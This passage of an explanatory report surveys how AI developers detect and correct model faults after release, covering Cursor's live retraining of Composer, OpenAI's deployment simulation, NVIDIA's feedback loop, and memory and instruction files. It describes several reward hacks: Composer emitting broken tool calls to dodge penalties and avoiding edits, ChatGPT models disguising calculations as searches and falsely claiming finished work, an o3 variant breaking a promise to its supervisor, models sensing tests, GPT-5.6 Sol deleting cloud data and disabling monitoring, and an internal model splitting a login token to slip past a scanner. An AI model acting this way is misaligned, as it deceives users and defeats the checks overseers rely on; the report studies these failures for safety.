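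Such a test is simple to run because a computer can search for "goblin". The same kind of reward could just as easily make a model slightly too confident or too familiar, and searching for a single word wouldn't reveal that. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training and, if one grows, subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. Both measures work only for traits that someone has already thought of. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour. These would be most valuable if they could find habits that no employee has noticed.

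## Cursor's Composer: retraining every few hours on user reactions

OpenAI took months to trace its goblins to a reward signal, and by then it was already training the next model. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, said in March 2026 that it was releasing new versions of its own coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours, each retrained on users' reactions to the last. This meant Cursor could correct a bad reward within a day, but it could also change the model several times before anyone noticed the problem.

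### How the loop works

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to people using Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (words and word fragments) of these interactions into rewards.
3. It uses these rewards to update the weights.
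4. Cursor runs its evaluations on the new version, including one called CursorBench.
5. If it finds no significant regressions, it releases the new version.

Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output. He would not give details of the reward.

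Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects. A user's computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who directs the work is much harder. Training on real users avoids that problem and removes some of the clues that a model is in a simulation. According to Cassano, models can sometimes detect a fake environment, and then they behave differently and try tricks that might earn more reward.

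Speed matters because it keeps the data on-policy, meaning it comes from the version of the model being trained. Suppose version 1 often changes files without being asked, users object, and an update mostly cures the habit. If Cursor kept training version 2 on complaints about version 1, it would be training against a habit that had almost gone, and version 3 might leave alone files that it ought to change. With a five-hour cycle, nearly all the complaints concern the current version, so training corrects the habit less as it becomes rarer. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of overshooting in this way.

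User reactions are still a noisy signal. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the developer can reward the attempts that beat the average. A real user's request produces only one attempt. If the user is happy, the model may have done well or the task may have been easy, so Cursor needs very large batches to make progress. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because people who dislike it will stop using it and give no feedback.

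### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or the margins of error, or say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

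The figures are averages, so they don't show whether any particular failure became rarer. If 10% of responses used to draw a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%. Meanwhile, a fault that deleted a needed file once in 10,000 requests could become twice as common. Even if every case led to a complaint, this would raise the dissatisfied share by only 0.01 percentage points, which the overall fall would hide.

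The first two measures also depend on what users notice. An edit with a security hole may stay in the code because nobody has spotted the hole. Composer usually got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon to reflect a bug that appears a month later. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, so the test may also have measured something close to what training encouraged. The A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

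### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Composer learned two ways to do this, both of which let it avoid low scores on difficult tasks.

The first involved tool calls. To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid requests. Composer began to produce invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it did not receive the negative reward for failing.

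Cursor has not published its reward values, but simple numbers show why this paid. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is *p*, a real attempt earns an average of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

This is below zero whenever *p* is below 50%, so on those tasks a broken call scores better than trying.

| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
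|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

Training could produce the broken calls without anything like a plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. A discarded example doesn't directly teach the model anything. But training makes failed attempts less likely, so the model has to produce something else on tasks it tends to fail, and training never discouraged broken calls.

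The threshold may also have been higher than 50%. Many training methods compare each reward with the average, so discarding an example has the same effect as getting an average reward. If the average were 0.4, a broken call would have a better expected result than a real attempt at any task with less than a 70% chance of success.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. A real attempt then scores better whenever it has any chance of succeeding.

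The second hack was harder to correct. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Sometimes a question is the right response, such as when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Cursor does not explain, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and the model edited code less and less often. Cursor caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

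Cursor could not treat every question the model asked as a failure, because that would teach the model to guess. One possible solution is to reward the final result and subtract a small penalty for each question. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the penalty is 0.2, a question that raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% increases the expected reward from −0.2 to 0.4, so it is worth asking. A question that raises the chance from 90% to 95% reduces the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.7. Cursor has not published the formula it chose.

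### Does a reward hack act as a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempted hack effectively alerts developers to a problem.

The two cases support this only in part. Both hacks led Cursor to correct the reward that caused them. But Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through its own monitoring, and it does not say that user complaints led to either discovery. Its software was discarding the evidence of the broken calls, so an engineer who looked only at the remaining training data would have seen fewer failures on hard tasks and might have thought the model was improving.

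The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but a reward hack is possible only where it doesn't. Users will probably object if the agent stops working halfway through a task. They are less likely to object to flattery, or to code that fails only in cases they don't try.

Cursor can also find hacks in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes two on artificial coding tasks. In one, the model recovered a deleted part of a program from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both with AI monitoring tools. In either kind of training, a hack becomes a bug report only if someone is tracking the behaviour it changes.

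Frequent releases make such tracking more important. A five-hour cycle allows about 33 releases a week. If each release lowered the score on some ability by 0.1 percentage points, a comparison with the previous version would probably miss the drop, but after a week the loss would be more than three points. Comparing each release with a version from a month earlier would make slow declines much easier to see. Jackson and colleagues do not specify how far back Cursor's comparisons go.

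Rewarding a whole session is also an imprecise way to correct one known fault, because a session may contain hundreds of tool calls and a single call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor also inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before a mistake and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities for that turn only, without the hint. Cursor gives no figures on how much rarer the targeted faults became.

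### NVIDIA's slower loop

At the chipmaker NVIDIA, people chose which failures to fix. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees and receives about 2,000 queries a week. A model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised components. The system also rephrases the question before searching for documents.

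Over three months, employees gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings, rating roughly one answer in 20. The team attributed 26 of the negative ratings to routing errors. In one case, an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada offers, and the router sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. The team estimated that about 16 more came from bad rephrasing. In one of these, the system expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" when it stood for Real Estate & Site Services.

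The team then fine-tuned a small model for each job, to replace a model almost nine times as large.

| | Large model | Fine-tuned small model |
|---|---|---|
| Routing accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Routing time | 0.26 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Rephrasing accuracy | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Rephrasing time | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

The gains in speed are clear, but there is little evidence that either error became rarer. The new router was no more accurate overall than the old one. Its test set had about 274 examples, including perhaps 13 of the 32 misrouted questions that the team had corrected. Its score of 96% means it got about 11 examples wrong, which could include most of those 13.

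In the rephrasing test, an AI model generated all 5,000 training and test examples from just four real errors, so good results do not show that the system can handle unfamiliar acronyms. The improvement also amounts to only 18 or 19 of the 500 test questions, which could be chance.

After the fine-tuning, the system answered both of the questions quoted above correctly, but Shukla and colleagues do not report how often either kind of error occurred in real use afterwards. The other 453 complaints, 91.5% of the total, had different causes that this round of fine-tuning did not address.

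Finding causes took most of the effort. NVIDIA's team read 250 complaints by hand to look for rephrasing errors and concluded that this would not scale. For routing, it used an AI judge, which flagged 140 errors, of which only 32 were real. (The paper reports that the judge detected routing errors with 77% accuracy, but in these figures 77% is the share of false alarms.) Unlike Cursor's average satisfaction figures, the manual work gave the team specific faults that it could count again later.

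### Forgetting during repeated retraining

Shukla and colleagues leave for future work the problem of how to keep retraining a model without damaging what it already does well. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. NVIDIA reduced this risk by retraining small, separate components, whereas each update to Composer changes the one model that handles every task.

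Several studies suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two by training a small Qwen model to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster but did more damage to earlier abilities. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models taught one task after another forgot little with reinforcement learning but a great deal with supervised fine-tuning. A common explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs (on-policy data), while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate examples from other sources.

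Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute that explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They changed two settings in supervised fine-tuning: the learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (the number of examples in each update). With lower settings, a model trained on a tool-use task scored 1.03 percentage points worse on that task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier performance.

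They also trained a model on science questions and then on tool use. With aggressive settings, it reached 64.26% on tool use but lost much of its science ability, which testing only tool use would have missed. With gentler settings, it learned tool use and kept nearly all its science ability. An on-policy method also caused heavy forgetting when its settings were too aggressive.

Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing the settings that maximise

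change on the new task + average change on earlier tasks.

By this measure, the aggressive settings in the first example were 8.24 points worse (9.27 − 1.03), although they did better on the new task. The earlier tasks included refusing harmful requests, which a developer fixing coding faults might not think to retest.

Cursor's on-policy data may therefore help Composer keep its abilities, but does not guarantee that it will. These experiments also involved far fewer rounds of training than Cursor could run in a week, and none used feedback from real users.

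### Learning to please the grader

Repeated training can also teach a model about its grader instead of the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted tasks finished by any means. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

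| Version | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it far more honest, but learning that the grader wanted completion did not make it less honest, since the 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew on average during training, though the evidence was mixed on some evaluations.

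This tendency is hard to train away because, whenever the grader is right, a model that satisfies the grader gets the same score as one that does what its developers intend. Penalising a bad action may only teach the model what this grader checks.

Ordinary reward pressure could produce both of Composer's hacks, so they do not show that it has any concept of a grader. But counting broken calls as failures removed the reward for only one trick. To find out whether a broader tendency to exploit rewards remained, Cursor would need to test Composer in new situations where the behaviour that earns the most reward conflicts with the user's interests.

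### Models that edit their own weights

Developers may eventually be able to correct a model without a training run. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight open model access to its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a way to test itself. The model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, so it rewrote some of its weights to reduce this. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

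Before submitting an edit, the model saw how it performed on practice problems reserved for this check. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions, and two of the other three produced statistically significant improvements. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or broke themselves. A developer could use this method on a fault found after deployment, but the edited model would need the same checks as a retrained one.

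### Since SpaceX bought Cursor

It is unclear whether the five-hour retraining loop is still running. On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. It promised more computing power and stronger models but did not mention live retraining. By the end of November, the product had been renamed Grok Build. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product kept its agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes the agent architecture as rebuilt.

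The newer models still learn from Cursor's users, but not necessarily within hours. Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI developer, trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including people's interactions with agents. They then used reinforcement learning on difficult problems in realistic environments. Cursor says Grok 4.7 uses a new, larger base model and had a longer reinforcement learning run, with more weight on problems that take many hours.

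Such long tasks don't suit a five-hour cycle. If an agent works for six hours and the user reviews the result the next morning, Cursor may already have replaced the version that did the work. Cassano therefore expected the company to lengthen the cycle. The feedback would be less frequent, but Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer, because users would be judging finished work.

The changes that live training made to Composer's weights do not carry over to a new base model. The rule that a broken tool call counts as a failure is easier to keep, if the people who design the next reward know why it was added.

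## OpenAI's deployment simulation: testing new models on past conversations

Cursor learned how each new version of Composer behaved by releasing it to users. OpenAI has developed a way to catch some faults before release by having a new model answer messages that people sent to an older one. Someone still has to decide which faults to count, and OpenAI finds some of them by searching real conversations.

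### Searching for conversations that went badly

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search of past ChatGPT conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use them. AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, considered whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, and grouped the problems they found by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour.

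In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, which could have meant a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which, and wrote a macro that deleted whole rows without making a backup. The user ran it and complained that it had deleted all their data. A judge that saw only the request and the code might have approved the answer, because only the user's next message made the mistake obvious.

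A worsening mood is only a modest clue to a violation, even if violations are twice as common in those conversations. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates, but if 1% of ordinary conversations contained a violation and 2% of those with a worsening mood did, 98 of every 100 conversations selected by mood would contain none. People also get upset for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Searching by mood will also tend to miss flattery, as user reports do.

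The judge finds some conversations by luck. ChatGPT once polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam, and the judge picked out the conversation only because the message sounded distressed.

As a judge, GPT-5 matched human experts' severity ratings more closely than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models did, and it was better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. But the test set contained a higher share of bad answers than real traffic does, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of flags in practice.

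OpenAI uses mood only to decide where to look. It does not train models to improve mood, so it avoids the risk it took when it trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How OpenAI replays conversations

A search like this finds faults only after users have run into them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, which looks for faults in a model before its release. It has five steps:

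1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest, including the old reply.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI is considering for release, writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. AI graders count how many replies show each listed behaviour. That rate is the forecast.
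5. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders count the same behaviours in real use, and the company compares the two rates.

For example, if the graders find 20 false claims of finished work in 100,000 new replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. If the rate in real use is 30 per 100,000, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI's usual launch tests include "challenging prompts", which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. These prompts test how a model handles hard cases, but don't measure how often it will fail in ordinary use, where such prompts are rare.

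Replaying old conversations can't show how people might use a more capable model differently. The candidate also writes only one reply per conversation, so the test could miss a fault that builds up over a long exchange. OpenAI simulated several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four of OpenAI's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The study left out conversations with attached files and those from business accounts or people who had opted out.

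The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or the encouragement of delusions. Most of the other nine involved misleading the user, such as by falsely claiming to have finished a task. Flattery was not on the list, although it was the fault OpenAI's launch tests had failed to measure in April 2025.

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI puts the worst errors at roughly tenfold, though one GPT-5.4 forecast was off by a factor of 21. These five behaviours show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

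| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

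False reports about tools tripled, almost exactly as the first forecast predicted. The last two forecasts would have misled anyone relying on them, because they predicted an improvement and there was a decline.

The most widely quoted result is that simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. The figures cover only harmful content, and only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation was right in 12 of the 13 such cases across three releases, and challenging prompts in seven. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% without mentioning either condition.

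Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test could not detect a change in either direction. Without extremism, simulation's lead is much smaller, with nine out of ten correct against seven for challenging prompts. With small changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16.

A simpler method is to predict that each behaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. Simulation was more accurate than this method for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues found no evidence that simulation was more accurate overall. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially. Those cases matter most for a launch decision, and a forecast of no change cannot predict them.

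The GPT-5.4 forecasts deserve more trust than the others, which the researchers made after the fact. The researchers registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but they could not have informed the launch because they came after the release.

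After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the figures it was using for comparison. Before the corrections, simulation had estimated rates more accurately than challenging prompts for eight of nine kinds of harmful content. Afterwards, it did so for six.

Even a forecast that was perfect at release could become inaccurate, because a typical behaviour's rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's edits to the system prompt.

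### Calculator hacking

ChatGPT's models have a browser tool for searching the web. Starting with GPT-5.1, they sometimes used it as a calculator while behaving as though they had run a search. A user who asked for 17% of 2,340 might get the right answer but believe that ChatGPT had looked something up when it had only done a calculation. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking.

The habit was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT during the period. They found it when they ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so the audit would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single success with a fairly common fault, and the researchers knew there was something to find.

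The fault also came back. In GPT-5.1 it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. It fell to 11 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2, then more than tripled in GPT-5.4, although it had been forecast to almost disappear.

To find out why some forecasts were so wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again. Because the model and messages were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from these two sources. If the simulation had matched the real service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed.

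OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when it later simulated the deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol. A count from real use would be more convincing, because an earlier version of the simulation badly underestimated the same fault.

### Can the model tell it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote the messages.

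Williams and colleagues checked this by showing GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests. The clues in conventional tests were usually crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

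They also looked for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the answer, which OpenAI calls metagaming. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 76% of tests designed to detect reward hacking. A good score on such a test may be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it isn't reasoning about a grader.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Agents are much harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would also be dangerous, because the model could delete or leak data during the test.

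OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate what each tool would have returned. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

OpenAI measured realism by asking another model to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. In later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the figure was about 42%, so the simulated continuations were still hard to identify, but less so than before.

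Astra may be detecting that the simulated tasks are tests. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra may also just write about tests more often than older models do. Even so, the close match between real and simulated chats for GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer agents.

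### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's recent conversations, because they are private. Researchers elsewhere can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models write fresh final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in those replies with the rates in real use. In the version of this test that Williams and colleagues report, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour about 64% of the time, compared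 with 50% for guessing.

This result is surprisingly good for such old conversations. About two-thirds of them had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate when tested on them.

WildChat was much less useful for predicting six faults connected with tools and longer tasks, such as false claims of finished work. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only slightly worse on average, but about three times worse for concealed uncertainty, where the evidence is often a doubt that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer.

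An outside researcher can therefore run this test but can't check how accurate it was. Sheahan and Carroll could check only because they had OpenAI's private data. For another company's model, nobody outside that company knows whether tests using WildChat have similar errors.

### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault at exactly that rate would occur about 500 times a day in a product that answers 100 million messages a day. But the chance that a sample of 100,000 messages contains even one case is

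1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%.

A test of that size would miss the fault about 61% of the time. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need about 600,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

One case is rarely enough to reveal a new kind of fault. When Williams and colleagues searched for unknown misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real use, they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times. To be 95% sure of catching every new type in about 700,000 conversations, allowing for up to ten types, they calculated that each would have to occur at least once in about 35,000 conversations, which would produce an expected 20 cases. A fault that occurs once in 200,000 replies would appear only three or four times.

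Replaying more conversations helps, but the number needed rises quickly as faults get rarer. The researchers suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate to account for the oversampling. This helps only if somebody can identify those conversations. A dangerous action that depends on a tool the old model never had may not appear in any of the replayed conversations.

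### Has a forecast changed a release?

A forecast makes users safer only if someone acts on it. OpenAI says that deployment simulation has helped to "inform mitigations and deployment decisions", but gives no example. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, but doesn't identify a release that the company delayed or a model that it retrained because of a simulation.

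The clearest documented warning came before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated coding sessions, the model took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, more often than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of staff use showed a similar increase. OpenAI released the model anyway, stressing that such actions were still rare. It advised users to supervise the agent's work, especially on long tasks, and said reducing the behaviour was a major research focus for later models.

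The forecast was right, and the main immediate response was advice to users, which hospital investigators would class as a weak remedy. That may have been reasonable if the actions were rare enough and the model useful enough, but OpenAI did not publish a rate at which it would have responded differently.

In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and a similar gap remained after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. But flags for searching for credentials became more common.

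It is harder to say whether the earlier forecast led to this improvement. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout Astra's training, and it had other reasons to make them, including a security incident involving earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the simulation as evidence that Astra is better aligned, not as the reason for any particular change.

OpenAI has documented one case in which failures did halt a model's use and lead to retraining, but they were found during real use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff saw it misbehave in ways the existing tests had missed. In one session a scanner blocked a command because it contained a login token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran.

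OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access only after this test. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards, though it does not say how many sessions that covered.

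Here, replay helped OpenAI test a fix for known failures, which is easier than predicting new ones. The company could rerun the old situations with the new safeguards and see what happened, without estimating how common those situations were.

Holding back a release because of a forecast requires more confidence in the forecast. OpenAI acknowledges that when a simulation is known to be badly wrong occasionally, a predicted increase may be real or an error in the simulation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it reduced this problem by comparing simulations of the old and new models run in the same way, so that some of the errors would cancel out. The comparison suggested that false claims of finished work in ChatGPT would fall by about 30%. But OpenAI used a loose statistical threshold, which about one in ten behaviours with no real change would pass by chance, and did not correct for testing many behaviours.

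OpenAI has not always completed the last step, comparing its forecasts with real use. It replayed conversations before releasing GPT-5.5, as it explained at the time. By the release of GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts, and it promised to prioritise such checks in future system cards. The safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra system card, published in September 2026, forecast misbehaviour in internal coding work but not in ChatGPT.

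## Memory features and instruction files: lessons kept outside the model

OpenAI replays conversations to decide whether a new set of weights is ready for release. A lesson can also be kept outside the weights, in a written note that software gives the model in later sessions. Writing the note takes seconds, and users can often do it without the developer's help.

### How a written lesson reaches the model

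A coding agent building a page for an online shop might price a £12 mug at £1,200 because the shop's database stores prices in pence. For a programmer's correction to help next week, someone has to summarise it in a note, the software has to store the note and retrieve it for the right task, and the model has to follow it.

Each step can fail. The summary may be too narrow ("the mug costs £12") or too vague ("check prices carefully"). The software may save the note where later sessions don't look, or lose it when cleaning up files. To retrieve notes, many systems convert the new task and every stored note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the closest matches. A request to add a refund button may not closely match a note about displaying prices, even though the agent needs the same fact for both. Even when the system retrieves the right note, the model may not follow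 it.

If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the note prevents the mistake in about 66% (0.9⁴) of the cases where it matters. A bad summary can do more harm than a failed retrieval because it affects every session that uses it, rather than just one.

Reflexion (2023) was an early method for keeping lessons outside the model. After a failure, an agent wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and used it to plan better. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises Reflexion and several later methods because they write text for single interactions, so knowledge doesn't accumulate over the long term. Newer systems keep notes from one task to the next.

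### Where products keep their notes

*Personal memory* belongs to one user. ChatGPT's memory began as a list of short notes that the user could read and delete. In April 2025, OpenAI also let the chatbot draw on earlier conversations. Later that year, Anthropic added memory to Claude as an editable summary of the user's chats, with a separate summary for each project (a folder of related work).

*Instruction files* are plain text files in a code project, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which programmers describe the project and its conventions. Claude Code loads them automatically in every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects with such a file. The files in its study averaged 641 words.

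*Shared lessons* reach every agent a team or company uses. Replit, whose customers build apps by describing them to an agent, introduced two kinds in June 2026, according to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blog posts. Custom Instructions go into every project automatically. Skills are instructions for a particular kind of task, which the agent loads only when needed. Teams can share these files and keep a history of changes.

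| Where the note is | Who benefits | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal memory | One user | When the product includes it in a chat |
| Instruction file | Everyone whose agent works on that project | Every session in the project |
| Shared instructions | Everyone on the team | Every session in every project |
| Shared skill | Everyone on the team | When the task seems to call for it |

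### What happens to the note about pence

If the programmer's correction is saved in personal memory, the agent gets prices right for that programmer, but a colleague's agent still makes the same mistake. An instruction file protects the colleague too. A shared instruction would also reach the accounts team, whose own database stores prices in pounds, so the agent there may divide by 100 and list the mug at 12p. The more widely the note is shared, the more important it is that it names the database it applies to.

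In an unrelated task, such as fixing the login page, the note doesn't help. The model still has to process it, which costs money, and it may distract the model. Gloaguen and colleagues saw a small model, GPT-5.1 mini, issue several commands to find its instruction file and then read the file more than once, although the text was already in its prompt.

Outdated notes are a bigger problem. If the shop later converts its database to pounds, an agent that follows the old note will make the error the note was meant to prevent, but in the opposite direction. Checking the note when the programmer wrote it would not have helped, because it was correct then. Someone has to remember the note when the database changes.

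A colleague may then add a second note that prices are in pounds, without removing the first. A careful agent would check the database to settle the contradiction, but a less careful one might follow whichever note came last or was worded more firmly, so two sessions could reach different answers.

If someone deletes a note, the agent goes back to behaving as it would have without it, because the weights never changed. A bad note is therefore easy to undo, but a colleague who is tidying up can also undo a good one by accident. If the product stores past conversations as well as notes, deleting only the note may not be enough, because the software could extract the same lesson from the old conversation again.

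### Experiments in which agents write their own notes

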